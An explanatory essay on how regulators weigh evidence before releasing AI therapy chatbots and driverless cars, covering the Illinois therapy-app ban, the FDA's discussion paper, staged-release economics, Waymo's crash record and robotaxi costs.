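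Joe Braidwood shut down his therapy app, Yara AI, because he decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. The language models behind it struggled to track changes over time, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). That made it hard to judge whether a user still belonged on the app or needed more help. A test of single questions and answers would not reveal this fault, because each reply can look sensible while the user gets worse.

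### The Illinois ban

In August 2025, Illinois became the first state to ban the use of AI tools for therapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state. They can use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting tasks, but they cannot let it talk to patients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials, but not chatbots that have done well in trials, so Therabot could not be used as a therapist in Illinois however strong the evidence for it.

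Other states chose lighter rules in 2025. Nevada barred companies from presenting their AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allowed therapy chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and restricted what companies can do with users' data.

Supporters of the Illinois law emphasized the danger to people in crisis. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, accepts that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist. But he calls it "such a privileged position" to respond to a shortage of professionals by offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts (Shastri 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*).

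Hillman is right that a cheap substitute can become an excuse for not paying for real care. A state that gives poor patients a chatbot may feel less pressure to raise what Medicaid pays therapists. But the ban did not supply any therapists. His argument is strongest for suicidal patients, but the law also covers people with mild anxiety. A narrower rule could have required apps to screen users and refer the most seriously ill to a human, although Yara's experience suggests this is hard to do reliably.

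### What people use instead

Users in Illinois who try to download Ash, a therapy app, get a message in which its maker complains that the state has banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm, Shastri reports. The maker has an obvious interest in saying so, but the law does leave this gap. It covers companies that offer therapy, so a general chatbot that makes no such offer can have the same conversation with the same user.

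General chatbots already have far more of these conversations than therapy apps do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, nearly as many as ever used Woebot.

Young people use chatbots for milder troubles too. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a generative chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Of those who had asked, 93% found the advice helpful, though this is weak evidence that their mental health improved.

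These figures show that the substitute exists, but not that strict rules push people toward it. McBain and colleagues did their survey before both the Illinois ban and Woebot's closure, which means that many people had evidently chosen general chatbots for other reasons, such as price and quality. A better test would compare changes in chatbot use in Illinois with those in neighboring states after August 2025.

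Even modest switching could matter, as it did when OxyContin users turned to heroin. Suppose a therapy app does each user 1 unit of net harm, and a general chatbot does a person with the same problem 3 units. Banning the app would increase total harm if more than a third of its users switched to the chatbot. If the chatbot is the safer of the two, the ban would help both the users who switch and those who stop. Nobody has compared the two kinds of product well enough to say which case is more realistic, and both products change with every new model.

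One way to close the gap is to regulate conversations by their content, whatever the company calls its product. A California law in force since January 2026 partly does this for companion chatbots by requiring operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law does not require anyone to show before launch that the procedure works.

### The FDA's discussion paper

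When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health chatbots, the agency had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. On August 18, 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. The paper changes no rules. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

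The paper sorts software by two questions. One is how much the software does, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels:

- it gives information without directing anyone to act,
- it directs the user toward an action,
- it acts under a health professional's supervision,
- it acts on its own.

The other question is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. A chatbot that explains a breathing exercise would rank low on both scales. One that tells a patient with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium would rank much higher, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive.

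A generative chatbot can receive more different inputs than anyone could test. The FDA therefore suggests assessing its competency, much as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The developer would first put the software through standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety, then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for instance with actors playing patients, or by running the software on real cases without showing anyone its answers. Lenz thinks these steps are ordinary device testing under new names. She also notes that the paper does not explain how a developer should decide which answers are acceptable when the software can reply differently each time.

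The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. The gain formula shows who would benefit. Suppose a new therapy chatbot has a 30% chance of being bad (q = 0.3), a bad one causes 8 units of harm a year, and further testing would take a year.

| Group | Gain from testing if harm goes unnoticed for two years | Gain from testing if monitoring finds it in six months |
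|---|---|---|
| Has a therapist (b = 1) | +4.1 | +0.5 |
| No therapist (b = 5) | +1.3 | −2.3 |

If monitoring is poor, people with and without a therapist are both better off if the FDA insists on the test. If monitoring is good, people without a therapist would do better with immediate release, while those with one would still slightly prefer to wait.

Monitoring a chatbot is easier than monitoring a drug in one respect, because the company can record every conversation. The paper's ideas include repeating the standard tests periodically and having clinicians review a sample of conversations, which could catch a dangerous reply within days. But the record ends when the user closes the app, and the company cannot tell whether someone who never came back got better, lost interest or died. To find out, it would have to follow up a sample of users, and those with the least contact with doctors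 would be the hardest to trace.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make this trade. The agency's guidance already allows it to leave some questions about a device's effectiveness until after the device goes on sale, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

An idea in the paper could also lower fixed costs. Companies that make language models could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. A small company building a chatbot for farm workers who speak an indigenous language would not have to document the underlying model from scratch, though it would still have to test the finished product.

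The paper leaves open which chatbots count as medical devices. Until the FDA settles that, a company can lower its regulatory burden by claiming less for its product, as Darcy's team plans to do. MedTech Dive reports that the glucose sensor company Dexcom similarly said it did not need to submit its generative AI feature, which gives users personal wellness recommendations, for premarket review.

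### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Clinicians' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This would help small clinics, which have neither the staff nor the data to check a language model. It would also spare doctors some liability, so the groups have an interest in the outcome.

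Companies worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, and lists better access in underserved communities among the technology's benefits. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. If they jump from one box of the grid to the next, companies will design products to fall just inside the easier box.

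The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier because patients use it directly. That objection is fair for a tool that helps someone prepare questions for an upcoming doctor's visit, but it is less convincing for therapy chatbots, because many of the people who need them most have no visit scheduled. A rule that allowed lighter testing whenever a professional checks the output would mainly benefit products for patients who are already in care.

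One of the Chamber's more useful requests is that the FDA count errors in both directions. A chatbot can fail to send a suicidal user to the emergency room, or it can send thousands of people there who did not need to go. If the standard penalizes only the first mistake, developers will make chatbots that respond to any mention of sadness with a hotline number. An uninsured user who is told to go to the emergency room could face a large hospital bill, and a user who has already tried the hotline gets no further help from the chatbot.

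Patients were firmer in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards benefits patients only if somebody does the monitoring. Follow-up trials of cancer drugs have been slow after accelerated approval, which suggests that the monitoring obligation should be binding before launch.

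### An economic model of staged release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a similar compromise, in which a limited number of people use a product first. Their model has a single developer, identical households and two periods. The AI benefits each user but may harm that user and everyone else, and nobody knows by how much. In the first period, the developer can release it to everyone, to nobody or to a limited number of testers. If the test is informative, everyone learns more about the harm before the developer decides on full release in the second period.

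An unregulated developer releases too much because it ignores most of the harm to others. The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to the damage. This works in the model if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but developers tend to be more optimistic. A developer who thinks the damage will be close to zero also expects the tax to be close to zero, and goes ahead. The regulator could charge in advance and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but it cannot observe what the developer believes. If it asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, since that lowers the tax. Charging for damage afterwards also fails if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

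Direct control avoids these problems. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release. When it is high, the regulator caps the number of testers and later approves or withdraws the product depending on the results. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome without the regulator having to know what the developer thinks. The best number of testers is

n = κ·(α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

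where

- N is the size of the population,
- κ is the number of testers that guarantees an informative result,
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how the chance of an informative result grows with the test, since that chance is (n/κ)^α,
- Λ is the expected future benefit per person of having the information, divided by the expected loss from adding one tester now.

In a population of one million, with κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 testers, which gives a 50% chance of an informative result. An optimistic developer who believes Λ is 0.02 would want all 10,000. Doubling the expected value of the information quadruples the number of testers, so a modest disagreement about risk leads to a large disagreement about how many people to expose.

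Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who ignore the harm a product does to them, because of misinformation or poor self-control. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night seems to fit this description. When users ignore the harm, the developer can charge more, and the gap between what it wants and what is best for society widens. The two-stage policy still works in this case.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. It uses the regulator's own view of the risks to define the best outcome, which rules out an overcautious regulator. It assumes that withdrawing the product ends all its effects, but a suicide is permanent and dependence can outlast the app. It also assumes that the government can compensate anyone who loses, but in practice regulators do not compensate people for waiting a year for a chatbot.

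### Who would go first

Who takes part in a test matters a great deal with real patients, though not in the model, where every household is identical. Suppose a chatbot's expected harm is 6 units per user, including harm to others, and its benefit is 5 units for the 90% of people who have a therapist and 10 units for the 10% who do not. The average benefit is 5.5 units, so the regulator in the model would restrict the chatbot to a test. Yet immediate access would produce an expected net gain of 4 units for each person without a therapist. If these people filled the places in the test, it would do more good than harm, even before counting the value of the information.

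This is an argument for offering early access first to people with bad alternatives, provided the harm is no worse for them. But it may well be worse, because someone without a therapist has nobody to notice a bad reply. People have also long objected to testing products on poor people for everyone else's benefit. Their consent means less when the alternative is no care at all. A fair test would need human backup during the trial and a promise that participants can keep using the product if it works.

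When developers can choose whom to test, they usually recruit whoever is easiest to reach. The first Woebot trial, for example, recruited participants through a university's social media site. If testing ran through large teaching hospitals, most of the first users would live in cities and already have a doctor. The results might then be weak evidence of how the product works for people who would have waited longest for it, such as a farm worker with an old phone and limited English.

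A test can also miss a harm if it leaves out the people who are harmed. The Therabot trial enrolled only adults, while the best-known deaths were of teenagers. Even a test with the right participants can be too small. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people, and even then one case might look like a coincidence.

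### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

A study in Kenya shows how a generative tool can reach poorly served patients with a professional still in charge. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a problem. The clinician must look at red warnings but decides how to respond.

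Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors checked the records of 5,666 of them for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that without the tool, roughly a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

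With error rates that high, even an imperfect assistant could prevent many errors. The same tool might add little for an experienced doctor with plenty of time, so a regulator that judged it against such a doctor would underestimate its value in Nairobi.

It is less clear whether patients got healthier. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers worked from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI employees were among the researchers. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models.

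Clinicians at first left many of the software's red warnings unresolved, so Penda had to coach them and follow up with those who ignored the tool. A clinic that bought the same software without paying for this work would probably see a smaller benefit. A premarket review would not show the cost of this coaching, which the poorest clinics are least able to afford.

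## How much proof of safety driverless cars should need

A faulty therapy chatbot mainly harms its own users, but a faulty driverless car can kill a pedestrian who never chose to use one. Keeping driverless cars off the road also leads to deaths if they are safer than the drivers they would replace, since crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year. Because deaths are rare per mile, a company can hardly prove that its cars cause fewer of them until it has a lot of cars on the road.

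### Counting miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is very close to

e^(−r·n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, we set r to the human rate and ask for enough miles to push this chance down to 5%. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass by luck only one time in twenty. Solving e^(−r·n) = 0.05 gives r·n = 3.0, so

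n = 3.0/r

which is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Each death makes the test longer, because the fleet must then drive far enough that so few deaths would be unlikely at the human rate. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Deaths count regardless of fault, because the human rate includes them all. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty driverless taxi, and one person died.

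Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far longer, unless they are much better.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

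These figures seemed out of reach in 2016, when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half. That estimate comes from comparing its June 2026 mileage in four metropolitan areas with the December 2025 figure in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

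But Waymo drove those miles while running a taxi service, so they could not have served as a premarket test. It also keeps changing its software, so miles driven in 2023 are weaker evidence about the safety of the cars on the road today. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies, and that regulators should plan to revise their rules as results came in.

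### Launch early or wait

In 2017 Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly they improved. The 10% policy saved thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting did not save more lives over the long run in any scenario.

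A much simpler model shows where such large numbers come from. The lives saved in a year are

D·s·g

where

- D is the number of deaths with only human drivers, here 40,000,
- s is the share of miles that driverless cars drive,
- g is how much safer they are than human drivers.

Suppose that s rises by 2 percentage points a year after launch.

| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now at 10% safer, reach 90% after ten years | 321,000 |
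| Wait ten years, then launch at 90% safer | 151,000 |
| Launch now at 10% safer, never improve | 37,000 |

Launching early saves only about 26,000 lives in the first ten years. Most of its advantage comes later, because more people have already switched to driverless cars by the time the cars are very safe. RAND assumed that cars improve faster in use, which is plausible for software that learns from rare events. But if the cars never got better after launch, waiting for a 90% improvement would save four times as many lives as launching early (last row).

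One objection to early launch is that an early crash could turn the public against driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a backlash could stop the industry altogether. In the simple model, early launch would save only about 40,000 lives if it led to a ban lasting until year 21. It would still save more lives on average than waiting, unless the chance of such a ban was above 60%. This assumes that waiting carries no risk of a ban.

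Two crashes have caused serious backlashes so far. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that these crashes were enough to shut down driverless programs. Waymo kept operating and grew quickly, so the damage did not spread to the whole industry.

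A regulator also cannot know at launch that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, because proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method. The 10% policy therefore means launching on a good guess. A small first fleet limits the damage if the guess is wrong. If the cars in the simple model were 20% more dangerous than human drivers and nobody noticed for three years, they would cause 960 additional deaths, which is terrible but far below the possible gains.

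The model's benefits also depend on driverless cars replacing human drivers. A robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip adds a car to the road. But at Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58. By the injury measure, Waymo has passed the 75% threshold that RAND used for one of its strict policies. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles. Average American drivers would have been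 involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

The result depends on what "human drivers" means. Waymo used police crash records and mileage data from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways and vehicles such as trucks. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous. It also increased the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars could drive better than the group average and still drive worse than a careful person.

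The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why few people got hurt.

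The two studies find similar overall reductions in injuries but very different injury-crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo added unreported crashes and focused on the most dangerous districts, and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The choice of benchmark matters a lot, because using the lower one would shrink Waymo's San Francisco reduction from 90% to 47%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, though, since its count includes minor injuries that would never reach a police file.

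Results for small groups of road users are less certain. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's rate was a third of the human rate or more than three times the human rate.

Other studies have found similar results. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's first large analysis, which covered 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The advantage has therefore lasted while the mileage grew almost fortyfold.

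None of this shows that other companies' cars are safe. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors release little or nothing, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate the competitors' crash rates. The researchers want the federal government to make companies report mileage. That would improve post-market monitoring at little expense, without keeping any car off the road.

### What crash counts leave out

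A driverless car may harm someone without a collision, for example by blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that the companies fix it (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). San Francisco's emergency crews complained of blocked routes and slower responses, and a city supervisor proposed fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

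Nobody appears to have measured how many minutes patients lost, or whether any died as a result. Human drivers block ambulances too, but there is no benchmark for how often. Without those figures, nobody can say how much of the gain from fewer crashes these delays cancel out. The statistics also leave out close calls. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found several involving pedestrians and cyclists.

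Freeways are a larger gap, because both crash studies exclude them. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars. Waymo resumed freeway rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

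The fix did not work well enough. In the fall, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

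Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but it paused freeway rides in its other cities. Later that month it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The ban is a sensible use of a strict standard. Passengers can still take a Waymo on ordinary streets, so they lose only some time, and the company can keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. In the gain formula, b is small for the riders, while the possible harm falls on road workers standing a few feet from fast traffic. Waiting for an injury would have left those workers poorly protected, especially after an earlier fix had failed. But if the DMV required statistical proof about deaths before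 lifting the ban, Waymo might never return to freeways, because fewer people die per mile there than on other roads and the test would take even longer.

### Who dies on the roads

In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA. They included 7,314 pedestrians, 6,335 motorcyclists and 1,166 cyclists, who together made up more than a third of the total.

The risk is also very unequal. *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity* (Raifman and Choma, 2022) found that Black Americans died at more than four times the rate of white Americans per mile cycled, and more than twice the rate per mile walked. Native Americans have the highest road death rate per person of any racial group. The best evidence on income uses education as a rough substitute. *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths* (Harper, Charters and Strumpf, 2015)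 found that by 2010 the least educated adults died in vehicle crashes at more than four times the rate of the most educated. Poorer people tend to drive older cars with less protection, and many live beside wide, fast roads.

These groups have the most to gain from safer driving, and they would get some of the benefit even if they couldn't afford a ride. A man walking home from a night shift is safer when a driverless car replaces a drunk driver. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided, 179 would have involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. A long delay would therefore lead to the deaths of many people who would never have been customers.

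But they benefit only where the cars operate. Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, while about two in five road deaths happen in rural places. A delay today also causes few deaths directly, because the fleet is still small. The hundreds of thousands of deaths in RAND's scenarios come from delaying the widespread use of driverless cars, and rural or poor areas may be the last to get them.

If a regulator approves driverless cars too early, pedestrians, road workers and patients waiting for an ambulance also bear the risk, though they did not choose it. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. These people never consented to human drivers either, so their lack of consent alone cannot justify keeping out a safer car. The decision is harder when a car is safer on average but more dangerous for one group,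 such as road workers. A regulator could require a company to report results for each group of outsiders and to fix any increase in danger to one of them, so that gains at intersections could not offset new dangers in construction zones.

### How regulators set the bar

American federal law has no premarket review for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. A company needs special permission only if its car breaks one of these standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA can then exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer if the company shows that they are at least as safe overall as cars that comply. Waymo's early fleet had steering wheels and needed no exemption, so it avoided the strictest federal check, which depended on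 a car's interior design rather than how well it drove.

A House bill from early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles and require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The present limit reduces the number of people a bad design can hurt, but it also slows learning about how safe the cars are. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would take a little over two years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 90,000 would take about three weeks, but could do a great deal of harm in that time if the safety case was wrong. Raising the limit in steps, as results come in, would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

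States fill part of the gap. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and the DMV can restrict or withdraw them. Cruise lost its driverless permits, while Waymo lost only its access to freeways. New rules set stricter criteria for permits and standards for remote staff. They also require driverless cars to leave or avoid areas that officials close during an emergency (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Texas long required much less, but it is adding licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there (EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026)).

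None of these rules settles which human driver a car has to match. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting tens of thousands of deaths caused by humans. Streetsblog argues instead, in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), that being safer than such dangerous drivers is not much of an achievement. Both are right about the average driver. A car that is safer than the average driver saves lives and should be allowed on the road, but a regulator can still insist that the company fix dangers it knows about.

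Britain has set a higher legal standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. A careful and competent driver is not drunk, distracted or half asleep. In the United States, alcohol is a factor in about 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%, so such a driver might have roughly half the average death rate. Proving that a car was no worse than that would take about 550 million miles without a death, twice as many as for the average driver.

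British regulators will therefore have to rely on other evidence. Waymo, for example, compares its software in simulations with a model of an alert driver who is already watching the hazard. It also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't include situations nobody thought to simulate.

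The stricter test probably does less harm in Britain than it would in the United States. British roads have about 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, less than half the American rate, so each year of waiting leads to fewer deaths for the same amount of driving. Britain can also learn from crashes and near misses on American streets, much as European doctors learned from American stent trials.

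## Who can use driverless taxis, and what they cost

A driverless taxi, however safe, does little for people who cannot afford the fare, live outside the area it serves or cannot get into the car. Rules on safety, jobs and disability access affect who is left out. Some rules add a few cents per mile, while others add enough cost to keep the service out of a city.

### The cost of a paid mile

A taxi company earns money only when a passenger is on board, but it pays for every mile the car drives, including trips to the next pickup and back to the depot. The cost of each paid mile is

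(K/M + r)/u + w/(k·v)

where

- K is the price of the car with its sensors and computers,
- M is the number of miles it lasts,
- r is the cost per mile of charging, repairs, insurance, cleaning and parking,
- u is the share of miles with a paying passenger,
- w is the hourly cost of a person who oversees the cars,
- k is the number of cars that person oversees,
- v is the number of paid miles each car drives in an hour.

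Companies publish few of these figures, so the table uses invented round numbers. In it, a $60,000 car carries $40,000 of sensors and computers, lasts 250,000 miles and has a passenger for 60% of those miles.

| Cost | Per mile driven | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $0.24 | $0.40 |
| Sensors and computers | $0.16 | $0.27 |
| Charging, repairs and insurance | $0.35 | $0.58 |
| Cleaning and parking | $0.15 | $0.25 |
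| Total before human oversight | $0.90 | $1.50 |

Empty miles account for 60 cents of the $1.50. Research, mapping, head office staff and profit would come on top.

Human oversight can be a small part of a driverless taxi's cost or the largest part, depending on how many cars each person oversees. Suppose the overseer costs $20 an hour and each car drives 12 paid miles an hour. One remote worker for 20 cars adds 8 cents a mile, for a total of $1.58. A monitor who sits in the car adds $1.67 a mile, for a total of $3.17. Savings on the vehicle could not offset the cost of that monitor, since even a free car with free sensors would save only 67 cents a mile.

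The company also has to pay the monitor while the car waits for a customer. At times or in neighborhoods where a car drives only 4 paid miles an hour, the monitor adds $5 to the cost of each paid mile. A company under such a rule would keep its cars in the busiest districts, where they wouldn't help someone finishing a night shift on the edge of town.

Waymo's actual oversight costs seem closer to the low end. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. New fleets can need far more people. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car.

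### What researchers expected in 2020

Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, asked whether a driverless taxi could be as cheap as owning an ordinary car. They assumed that the taxi would have a customer 52% of the time and that its owner would make a profit of 27 cents a mile. To match the cost of a private car, the taxi would need a customer 100% of the time, and its owner would have to accept a profit of 17 cents a mile. In practice a taxi can't always have a customer, because each new customer would have to be waiting where the last one got out.

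Sharing rides could also close the gap. The average number of people in the car would have to rise from 1.67 to 2.2 to match the cost of a private car, and to 2.92 if the company also cut fares to persuade people to share. Nunes and Hernandez added that the comparison should include the time people spend driving. Including it favors driverless taxis, but probably most for well-paid customers who can work in the back seat.

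*Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles*, a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence, estimated that even in mass production, the hardware of a driverless car would cost three times as much as the vehicles poor households use, which could price out the people with the most to gain from safer travel. According to the commentary, robotaxis would probably save riders little, partly because regulators would still require human oversight, and shared rides were unlikely to suit people who risk losing a job if they arrive late.

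Driverless taxis still cost more per mile than owning a car. The American Automobile Association put the cost of a new car at about 77 cents a mile in 2025 for someone who drives 15,000 miles a year, and a used car usually costs less. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $19.69 around the end of 2025. At 77 cents a mile, that would cover more than 25 miles of driving, and the city is only about seven miles across.

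The service has grown despite its high prices. Waymo had about 700 cars in early 2025 and about 4,000 by September 2026, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). Its customers mostly seem to be choosing between Waymo and a human-driven taxi, and the price gap between the two is shrinking. In the spring of 2025, Obi found that Waymo's average fare was 31% higher than Uber's. By the end of the year it was 13% higher, before tips, which Waymo riders don't pay.

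The argument about oversight has held up least well over time. If one person can watch 20 or 40 cars, oversight adds little to the fare. It becomes a serious obstacle only if a law requires one person for each car.

Even at a low fare, most people who already own a car would keep it. Suppose a used car costs its owner $4,000 a year plus 25 cents a mile. If driverless taxis charged $1.58 a mile, only people who travel less than about 3,000 miles a year would save money by giving up the car. At $3.17 a mile, the limit falls to about 1,370 miles. The cost of owning a car is the wrong comparison for people who cannot drive, whose alternatives are a taxi with a driver, a bus, a favor from a relative or staying at home.

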